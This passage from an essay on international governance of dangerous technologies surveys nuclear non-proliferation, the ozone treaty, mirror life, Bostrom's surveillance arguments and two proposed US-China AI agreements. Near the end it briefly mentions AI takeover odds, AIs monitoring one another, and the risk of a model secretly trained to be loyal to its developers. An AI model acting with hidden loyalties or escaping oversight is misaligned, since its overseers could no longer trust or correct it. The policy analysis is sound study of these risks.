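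Stafford and Trager cite Dane Swango, a scholar who doubts that the treaty was really a trade. He thinks the United States was not committed to helping countries that joined and was willing to help some that stayed out. But he also records that many governments said they could not join unless they received something in return.

### Supplier controls after 1974

In May 1974 India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Under the treaty, exporters could still compete for customers by asking few questions about how their exports would be used.

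Seven exporters, including both superpowers, began meeting in London the following year. France took part, although it did not join the treaty until 1992. The exporters, known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published a common list of sensitive goods in 1978. They would export these goods only to buyers who promised not to use them for explosives and accepted inspections of whatever they bought. From 1992, a buyer without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections of all its nuclear material, not just what it had imported.

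Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union together blocked the competition between suppliers that would otherwise have helped countries get the bomb. According to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, they also shared intelligence and met regularly to discuss suspicious cases. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. Joint pressure stopped the test, and the non-proliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood treats the response as an important case of cooperation between enemies. South Africa still went on to build six bombs in secret.

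Governments had less success with private suppliers. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company in the 1970s, bought parts from European firms, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state, including those that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to have laws against helping private groups acquire nuclear weapons.

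In 2008, under American pressure, the suppliers also weakened their own rule by exempting India, which gained access to civilian nuclear trade without giving up its bombs.

### How much the treaty itself achieved

About 190 countries have joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined. In the treaty's first 55 years, only North Korea announced that it was leaving. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined after agreeing to give up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Stafford and Trager count nine nuclear-armed states, out of roughly 40 that could build a bomb.

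These numbers do not show that the treaty caused the restraint. Many members did not want a bomb, or relied on American protection. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it was secretly developing a bomb, and gave up the effort mainly because the United States threatened to withdraw its support. Iraq and Libya also ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were members.

The statistical evidence is mixed too. Several studies reviewed by Stafford and Trager find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. One also finds that countries that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme, but those countries may have been the least interested in weapons anyway.

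Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation through both consent and force. The superpowers had to coerce some states, but could do so only because most others complied willingly. This account fits the South Korean and South African cases better than one based on the treaty's promises alone. The regime's reliance on the superpowers also makes it vulnerable when they fall out. In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) warns that competition between the great powers is now eroding the whole regime.

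### Trading technology for restraint

Stafford and Trager modelled the treaty's bargain and applied the model to AI. Two countries race towards a breakthrough they call "transformative AI". In each period, a country that does research loses 1 unit of payoff, makes a discovery with probability *ν*, and causes an accident with probability *φ*. Each accident lowers both countries' payoffs by *λ*. Any discovery at the frontier might be the breakthrough, which benefits the winner and lowers the loser's payoff by *κ* in every later period.

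The countries can make a pact instead. The laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either country breaks the terms, both start racing. Each country's expected loss from accidents falls from 2*φλ* to *φλ* per period, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested.

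Whether both will keep the pact depends partly on the gap between them. In one of the paper's examples, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, since it has a fair chance of winning. If the gap is three or more, the leader has little to fear and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Both cooperate only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect" and see it in the history of the nuclear treaty. Some countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough away to find civilian help a good substitute.

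Surprisingly, higher stakes can make this pact easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager lower *κ* from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader no longer minds a race enough to share anything, whatever the size of the gap.

The leader could also pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but then the gap would keep growing. Once the laggard was too far behind to be a threat, the leader could stop paying. A laggard that expects this may refuse the money and race while it still can. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race.

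For the same reason, sharing can make the danger worse. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out without any pact, so giving it technology only brings it closer. A laggard might also do research in secret while it collects the leader's discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that the laggard gains from this in some cases, and the leader then refuses to share. The laggard does not gain if the breakthrough is likely to take a long time, or if accidents are very likely or damaging. In those cases the pact can work even if the leader cannot monitor the laggard.

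The model has a serious limitation here, because the leader never stops. The pact reduces accidents on the way to the breakthrough but guarantees that the leader gets there first. The model is therefore more useful for understanding how two leaders might treat everyone else than for understanding an agreement between them. If the leaders had halted, they could share only their existing discoveries, so this reward would run out unless they kept developing safer technology that others wanted.

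### Self-enforcing treaties

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett examined how a treaty can work if nobody can force countries to join or stay. He looked for treaties in which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simple example shows why such treaties tend to be small. Suppose that a country that restrains itself pays a cost *c* and gives every country, including itself, a benefit *b*, which is smaller than *c*. A group of *k* countries gains from joint restraint if

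*kb* ≥ *c*.

The treaty settles at the smallest *k* that satisfies this condition. If *b* is 2 and *c* is 5, that is three countries. Each member receives 6 and gives up 5. If one leaves, the other two no longer gain from restraint and stop as well, so the country that left loses its own gain. But an outsider receives 6 without giving up anything, and would get only 8 − 5 = 3 by joining as a fourth member. In a world of 100 countries, 97 therefore stay out, even though each country would gain 195 if all took part.

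Trade restrictions can change this. Suppose members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders, and trade with each partner is worth 0.1. A country that joins then gains the trade of the *k* existing members and loses that of the other 99 − *k* countries. Joining pays if

0.1*k* − 0.1(99 − *k*) ≥ *c* − *b*.

With the same costs and benefits, this needs at least 65 existing members, after which all the other countries want to join. A fund that pays 2 units of each newcomer's costs lowers the threshold to 55. The problem has become an assurance game with many players, in which countries join if they expect enough others to join.

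### The Montreal Protocol

Barrett's best example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987. It required them to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, and later amendments turned the cut into a complete ban. The treaty could come into force only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it, which reassured countries that ratified early that they would not have to make the cuts alone.

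Members also had to stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and to refuse certain imports from those countries that contained CFCs. The threat was believable because it was in members' interest to carry it out, as they did not want CFC factories to move abroad and undersell them.

China and India still held back, because they expected to need millions of refrigerators and could not easily afford the substitutes. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

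The CFC case is a poor guide to AI. Substitutes for CFCs were already in sight, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The American government estimated that cutting them would bring the United States benefits worth dozens of times the cost even if no other country did so, which made restraint the better choice for the largest player whatever others did. A country that kept using CFCs also could not gain a military advantage over its neighbours.

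Cheating was also easier to detect, because banned gases can be measured in the air, while a hidden data centre leaves no comparable trace there. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and the emissions fell.

A few countries outside the ozone agreement could do only limited harm to the ozone layer, roughly in proportion to the gas they released, but a single country that lost control of a superintelligence could cause the whole catastrophe. An AI agreement might therefore need almost every capable country to take part, or a reliable way to stop those that refused.

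### What could keep outsiders out of an AI race

The tools in the nuclear and ozone treaties have rough equivalents in AI:

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone layer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider gains | The freedom to build a bomb | Continued use of cheap CFCs | More powerful AI, perhaps a decisive lead |
| What an outsider loses | Nuclear fuel and equipment | Trade in CFCs and some goods | Advanced chips and rented computing power |
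| What a member receives | Civilian nuclear technology | Money for substitutes | AI services and research results |

**Chips** offer the strongest leverage. One Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company makes most of those chips, so a supplier group for AI could begin with fewer members than the nuclear supplier group did. Its members could copy the nuclear group's 1992 rule by selling large numbers of chips only to countries that accept inspections of all their big data centres.

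The United States could not run such a group alone. When it restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, it needed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls, which they did the next year. Today's controls also target China, which would have to lead the group with the United States. If China learns to make advanced chips in quantity and is still on bad terms with Washington, it could supply any country that the Americans refuse. The superpowers prevented this kind of competition between suppliers in the nuclear case, but there are already signs of it in AI. According to a Reuters headline of August 2026, carried in UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), the United States is demanding that countries choose a side in the AI race.

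Another problem is that cutting off future chip supplies would not stop countries from using the chips they already own. In the earlier example, a country with only 0.5% of the world's chips could repeat a frontier training run in three months.

**Access to AI services** could play the part that civilian nuclear power did in the treaty. It would be safer than exporting a reactor, because a country could use advanced models over the internet without receiving the models themselves, and the supplier could cut it off after a breach. But many countries already buy these services, so the promise of access would offer them little new. The threat of losing access would be more effective, but it would also give them a reason to build their own models.

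**Middle powers** such as Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Japan are in this position. Capri (2026) writes in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that most of them rely heavily on American technology companies for critical infrastructure, though they want more independence. He reports that the United States and China accounted for more than 70% of global investment in AI in 2025. He nevertheless wants the middle powers to lead on safety, because the United States and China have put their own interests first. The middle powers could pool money and equipment, as European countries did for the physics laboratory CERN, and set up common tests for AI systems.

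Capri's proposal could prepare rules for the two leaders to adopt later, but it could not restrain them. The middle powers have more influence over whether an agreement between the leaders lasts. The Netherlands and Japan control parts of the chip supply, and several others have the engineers and money to start an AI programme. These states would probably object to a permanent division into AI haves and have-nots, as their predecessors objected to a nuclear one in 1967. They would probably also ask for a share of the benefits and a say in the rules.

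**Open-weight developers** publish their trained models for anyone to download. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of the strongest open-weight models, so an agreement with Beijing would cover much of the supply. It would not bind Mistral in France or recall copies already downloaded. Limits on chips would do little to stop people from running or adapting published models, because this takes far less computing power than training one. The United States and China would have to agree on which models are too dangerous to publish, and persuade other governments to apply the same rule to their own companies. The rule would also take away one of Chinese companies' main ways of winning users abroad.

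### Mirror life

With nuclear weapons and AI, governments discussed restraint only after a race had begun or seemed about to. Mirror life may give them a chance to start earlier. Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and nearly all life uses the same form of each. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, and a few could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of reversed molecules.

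In December 2024 more than 30 scientists from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed it to be safe. Immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. If it escaped, it might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the signatories included researchers who had received a $3 million grant in 2019 to work towards mirror cells. It adds that much of the danger is speculative, since nobody knows how far a mirror organism would spread, how deadly it would be or whether anyone could contain it.

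The scientists gave their warning early. In 2024 they thought the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they did not believe anyone was then pursuing mirror bacteria. There is also little to gain by going first, because the useful products come from mirror molecules and do not require a living organism. For almost every government, joint restraint should therefore be better than advancing alone (C exceeds T), unless it believes it could control the organism as a weapon.

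Official bodies responded fairly quickly, though mostly with advice and conditions on research money:

- In Britain, the public research funder lists work towards mirror organisms among research with potential for misuse, in UKRI's *Statement on research with potential misuse risk*.
- In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. UNESCO's bioethics committee has gone further and called for a worldwide moratorium.
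- In July 2026 the American government barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms, in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Scientists who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal research money for up to five years.

The American policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar rules. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require Congress to pass a law. By September 2026 no government had banned mirror life by law, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, and scientists disagreed about whether governments should do so yet.

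A RAND strategy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommends that the United States approach China first and work openly with its scientists. It warns that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. The July policy makes cooperation with China harder in one respect, because it also forbids federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", which Huxiu reports include China.

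Governments also have to decide where a ban on mirror-life research should begin. Experts at a meeting reported by Britain's Government Office for Science (2025) wanted a clear line between mirror molecules and anything that can reproduce itself. But a laboratory could come very close to mirror life without crossing that line. Some scientists would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make medicines as well as the components of a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu's group in Hangzhou, one of the leading laboratories in this field, has made mirror copies of the ribosome's RNA. China would therefore lose some valuable research under a ban at that point, and Beijing might ask what the United States would give up in return.

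## Keeping the enforcers of an agreement in check

A ban on mirror life or superintelligence will hold only if somebody has the power to inspect laboratories and punish violators, and whoever has that power can misuse it. Schmachtenberger's second condition for a third attractor is that nobody can capture the system that prevents catastrophe. This condition becomes harder to meet as dangerous technology gets cheaper, because the enforcers have to watch more people.

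### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

His main example is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If physicists in the 1930s had found that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass were enough to make one, governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the ingredients from the economy. A few people would have started destroying cities.

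Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

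- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something highly illegal.
- States have no reliable way to solve the most serious problems between them.
- People and governments have very different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

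A rough calculation shows why it matters how many people could build a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. At one in a million, if only 1,000 specialists could build the weapon, there would be about a 0.1% chance that any of them would use it this way, and background checks could lower that further. If all eight billion people could build it, there would be about 8,000 would-be attackers. Police who had a 99.99% chance of stopping each one would still have a 55% chance of missing at least one. If they also wrongly suspected one innocent person in 10,000, they would arrest 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom expects the public would support locking people up at that rate after a few major cities had been destroyed.

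### The case for and against watching everyone

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a neck-worn device with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

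Bostrom argues for building such a system early because it would take many years to set up, and somebody could publish a simple recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. States might therefore build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could turn on. But he thinks a careful project begun in a calm period might forestall a worse one begun in a panic.

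Bostrom lists the main objections himself. Surveillance helps despots survive rebellions and lets an intolerant majority find everyone who lives differently. People who know they are on record may stop saying anything unusual. A world government would also be a single point of failure, since a faction that captured it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. He does not say which side is stronger overall.

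He suggests a partial remedy, "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate and each official sees only what the task requires. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

Bostrom's analysis gives two rival governments a reason to act early. He doubts that domestic surveillance would do much about arms races between states, and thinks it could just as easily make them worse. As long as only large data centres can train the most dangerous AI, the United States and China need to watch each other's data centres but not their own citizens. The argument for watching citizens gets stronger as better algorithms give small groups the same abilities. An agreement that slowed this spread would postpone the need for a much more intrusive one.

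### Replies to Bostrom

Surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this danger after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat Ye's father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If harsh policing doubled the number of would-be attackers, the police would have to halve the share they miss to keep the same number from slipping through. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel can't show how large the effect would be. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments could control the few dangerous lines of research at their source.

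Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that measures against catastrophe carry their own risks, which people who study extinction should count. They also ask why so many of these scholars dismiss outright bans on dangerous technology as infeasible. Their example of a successful ban is the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research after American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. Banning research means monitoring far fewer people than policing a finished weapon does. But weather modification was probably an easy case, because its military value was doubtful.

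In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the danger seriously but is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's solution. He asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic projects while giving strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. He is surprised by how little Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have harmed individuals, given how much they know. He also points out that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so there may be easy improvements. This is encouraging, but the companies' restraint may depend on courts, competitors and a free press, and a government that captured the system could remove all three.

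Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would decide what protecting humanity requires. They warn that a global security elite could provide this protection within the existing international hierarchy, and that a "hegemonic set of interests" could be passed off as the interest of humanity. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain. A government that tries to guard against every risk can therefore always find a reason for further measures.

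### Three dangers

An international body could outgrow its mandate. Its officials may believe that they need more access and more staff, and each new technology gives them a reason to ask for both. One member could also use the body for its own purposes, as the CIA reportedly did with the United Nations inspections in Iraq. In December 1999, the United Nations replaced that inspectorate, which had borrowed staff from governments, with one that employed its own.

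A second danger is that the two great powers rule everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already gives five countries rights it denies to all others. An AI agreement might go further, since the two powers could control both the chips and the most capable models. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower would in theory be enough to stabilise the world. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks how little a country that won the race could intervene in others and still keep the world stable. It suggests that after a successful American project, people could leave this question to superintelligent AI. Other countries would then have to trust both the United States and its AI.

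Governments could also use the agreement to tighten control at home. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council required every state to outlaw the financing of terrorism. The resolution did not define terrorism, and some governments used the laws that followed against journalists and political opponents. An AI agreement could similarly give a government an excuse to read researchers' messages or ban publications it dislikes. This could happen in democracies too. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites a European Parliament report on democratic governments that used spyware against their own citizens.

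The two great powers have little reason to protect anyone from the second and third dangers. Each would watch the other for hidden chips, but both might welcome more power over other countries and over their own critics.

### What the safeguards cost

**Narrow mandates** keep an inspectorate from growing, but also from adapting. Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed legal limit on computing power soon becomes too high. Inspectors who could lower the limit themselves would gain power over more and more people. Negotiators could write a schedule of lower limits into the treaty, but they would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve.

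**Dividing power** makes abuse harder but also slows the response to cheating. Suppose five members vote on whether to act, and each independently has a 10% chance of supporting an abuse and a 90% chance of supporting a justified response to cheating.

| Votes needed | Abuse goes ahead | Justified response goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 92% |
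| 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

A simple majority of the five members works well here because they are independent. If three of them depended on the same great power, that country could authorise almost anything. An agreement between two countries is harder to arrange, because if each has a veto, a country that cheats can block the response to its own breach. Each country therefore has to keep the right to respond alone, which gives it power that the other cannot check.

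**Inspecting machines instead of people** protects privacy with little downside while the machines are few and large. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre without learning what any citizen said or did. Bostrom suggests a similar approach for biology, where a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. But if it became possible to train a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers, inspectors would have to search homes and offices.

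**National regulators who watch each other** remove the need for a powerful central body. Brazil and Argentina, which had each worried about the other's nuclear programme, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, and each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The arrangement would offer outsiders little protection if the two governments colluded, so the IAEA inspects both countries as well.

**Expiry dates** let members end an arrangement that has gone wrong, but a good arrangement can also collapse at each renewal. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success, an agreement with five-year terms has only a 39% chance of lasting 50 years. With ten-year terms, the chance is 66%. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. This made the treaty more durable, but countries without nuclear weapons lost a chance to demand more disarmament.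 A better compromise might be to make the ban permanent and let only the enforcers' emergency powers expire.

**Rights of withdrawal** let members escape a captured inspectorate, but they also give a cheat a legal way out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea used this provision to leave. A longer notice period with continued inspections would slow a cheat's exit, but it would also keep members under a captured inspectorate for longer.

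### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has most of these safeguards. Its inspectors mainly monitor civilian nuclear material and have much less authority over weapons research that doesn't involve nuclear material. They cannot force their way into a building or arrest anyone. A government can also refuse individual inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the most experienced.

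The agency cannot punish a breach either. A board of 35 governments decides whether to report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. The agency also cannot expand its own mandate. It gained wider powers after its inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, but these apply only in countries that accept them in a separate agreement.

These limits make the system slow. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the plant was revealed. In Gan's example, a follower that advances in secret overtakes a halted leader within 12 months.

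The agency has nevertheless shown some independence. In March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, the agency's largest funder, invaded Iraq two weeks later. In 2005 it opposed ElBaradei's reappointment, without success. The agency could therefore report findings that its most powerful member disputed, but could not stop that member from going to war.

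A body that cannot punish anyone can still influence when others do so. On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Israel had clearly planned the attack well before the vote, but Iran accused the agency of providing a pretext and suspended cooperation with it a few weeks later.

Nobody has used the IAEA to oppress people, partly because it has so little power to abuse. An equally weak inspectorate for AI would leave the United States and China to punish violations. Keeping the inspectorate weak would therefore guard against an overly powerful international body, but increase the danger of rule by two great powers.

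### Deudney's mutual restraint

In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that security in the nuclear age requires a world government based on mutual restraint. He calls this kind of order "negarchy" and presents it as an alternative to both anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, and hierarchy, in which one authority commands the rest. Members of a negarchy bind one another through common institutions that are strong enough to prevent war but too limited to become despotic.

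*The Philadelphian system* presents his historical example, the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The US Constitution barred the states from keeping troops or warships in peacetime without the consent of Congress. But the states had their own militias, and the federal army was small, so neither level of government could easily dominate the other.

Deudney would apply the same principle to nuclear weapons. In one version, described in an interview with Luis Cabrera, a global agency would hold part of the launch codes, so it could prevent a launch but not order one. Two governments could similarly each hold a key to the largest AI data centres. But a country under nuclear attack might have to wait for the agency's permission to retaliate, which would weaken deterrence, and an enemy might try to destroy or capture the agency first.

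Others think this is too weak. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* contrasts Deudney's view with that of a "Weberian" school, which holds that only a world state with real authority can solve the problem of nuclear war. Such a state would be the single point of failure that Bostrom describes.

The American example supports both sides. The Union kept the peace among its members for more than 70 years, which would be a good record for an arms treaty. That peace ended when eleven states seceded, and the civil war that followed killed roughly 700,000 people. The Union had also left slavery largely to the states, so limits on the central government protected oppression within them. An AI agreement that respected each government's control over its own territory could also protect oppression there.

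### Ostrom's many centres

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people often manage shared resources well without a central ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule let farmers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. On some Spanish canals, farmers take turns using the water. The next farmer in line waits nearby and has an incentive to make sure the previous one stops on time.

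The arrangements that lasted shared several features. The users helped make the rules, and the monitors were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties began small and rose with repeated offences. Larger systems consisted of smaller groups that ran many of their own affairs. Ostrom called a system with many partly independent decision-making centres "polycentric", and later recommended this approach for tackling climate change.

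A polycentric system is difficult to capture because no single body controls it. For AI, the centres might include national regulators, chip suppliers, insurers and scientific societies in several countries. If one government corrupted its own regulator, the other centres could still raise the alarm. But many centres take longer than one body to agree on a response, and a developer could look for the weakest of them.

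Ostrom's villages could also survive some cheating. If each of 200 farmers independently has a 1% chance of stealing water each year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. The canal survives the theft, and a small fine may be enough to stop the thief from doing it again. Preventing a second offence is no use when the first one ends civilisation.

Smallpox is perhaps the closest test of shared restraint where one violation could kill enormous numbers of people. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, governments destroyed or handed over their samples until the only known stocks were in one American and one Soviet laboratory. International inspectors now visit both sites. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since a laboratory accident in Birmingham, England, in 1978. But according to Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union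 secretly produced the virus as a weapon. The arrangement did not prevent that violation, and the world escaped because nobody used the weapon.

Neither Deudney's approach nor Ostrom's has clearly succeeded in such a case. Both work best when members can survive a breach and correct it, so they suit AI only while a violation takes months and needs equipment that others can find. An agreement that preserved that delay would also need less intrusive enforcers.

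## Two proposed agreements on advanced AI

Two groups have drafted detailed agreements meant to keep any breakout slow enough for others to stop. Both begin with the United States and China and depend on counting chips. The AI Futures Project would let AI improve under joint supervision until it matched the best human experts, then pause development and use the AI to work on the remaining safety problems. Researchers at MIRI would halt development much earlier, possibly for decades.

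### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It recommends this policy, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that governments will adopt it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that American leaders in the story make only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. (Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, contributed to the scenario.) The story can therefore explore whether the plan would work if Washington tried it, but not how likely that is.

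Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, describes how the deal begins. The American president proposes it in 2029, and China accepts, partly because it fears what the United States would do with superintelligence. The two governments then take four steps:

1. They make companies declare their large purchases of chips. Within a year they have accounted for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100s' worth.
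2. They stop all new training while each side fits the other's data centres with devices that confirm the chips are only running finished models.
3. They allow chip factories to sell only to licensed data centres, which both sides can audit.
4. From 2030 they let training resume under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.

Investigators cannot trace about 1% of the chips. Satellites later find half of these, and the governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

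Once training resumes, developers would have to publish almost everything about how they build their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could then check whether a company had secretly trained its AI to be loyal to its bosses. Because progress would be slow and the methods public, dozens of companies in many countries would catch up with the leaders, and no company or president would have a monopoly. There would be no global regulator; each government would regulate its own companies, and other governments could see what those companies were doing.

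Compute keeps growing throughout the deal. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo warned that if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute and move even faster. He therefore wants the parties, if that happens, to destroy every data centre built after the deal. In the scenario, China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival's army could easily reach them. If the deal fails, each country destroys its own chips to keep the other from seizing them. This arrangement is called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

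By 2035 the best AI matches top human experts in every field, and the parties stop making it more capable. They keep it in guarded data centres with connections so slow that stealing a model over the network would take decades. AIs from different developers monitor one another, and billions of copies work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. In 2040 regulators begin to allow further progress, though the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

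The scenario's authors think it is unlikely to happen. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Hamamoto cites a range of 3 to 15% from one of the scenario's supplements, which also gives a 25 to 50% chance of a race at nearly full speed.

Even a successful deal would leave a lot of danger, which is why the scenario is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover if the United States attempts Plan A, compared with 25% if it races. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. These are personal guesses.

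### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote their proposal as a treaty, with comments on each article. The parties would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on their territory from building it. Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use:

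| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The treaty would set a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models. Its thresholds would outlaw work that was already routine, since developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

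Owners would have 120 days to move any group of more than 16 H100s into a declared data centre. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a project small enough to escape monitoring would be very slow.

But the number of operations needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began would take 10²² a little over four years later, and nobody would have to report it. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research that makes general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue.

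An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. A technical body under the council would propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the head of that body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible way to keep the limits up to date as algorithms improve without giving inspectors unlimited power.

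The unanimity rule is more troubling, because the council must also approve challenge inspections. As Article III stands, either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its spies and satellites.

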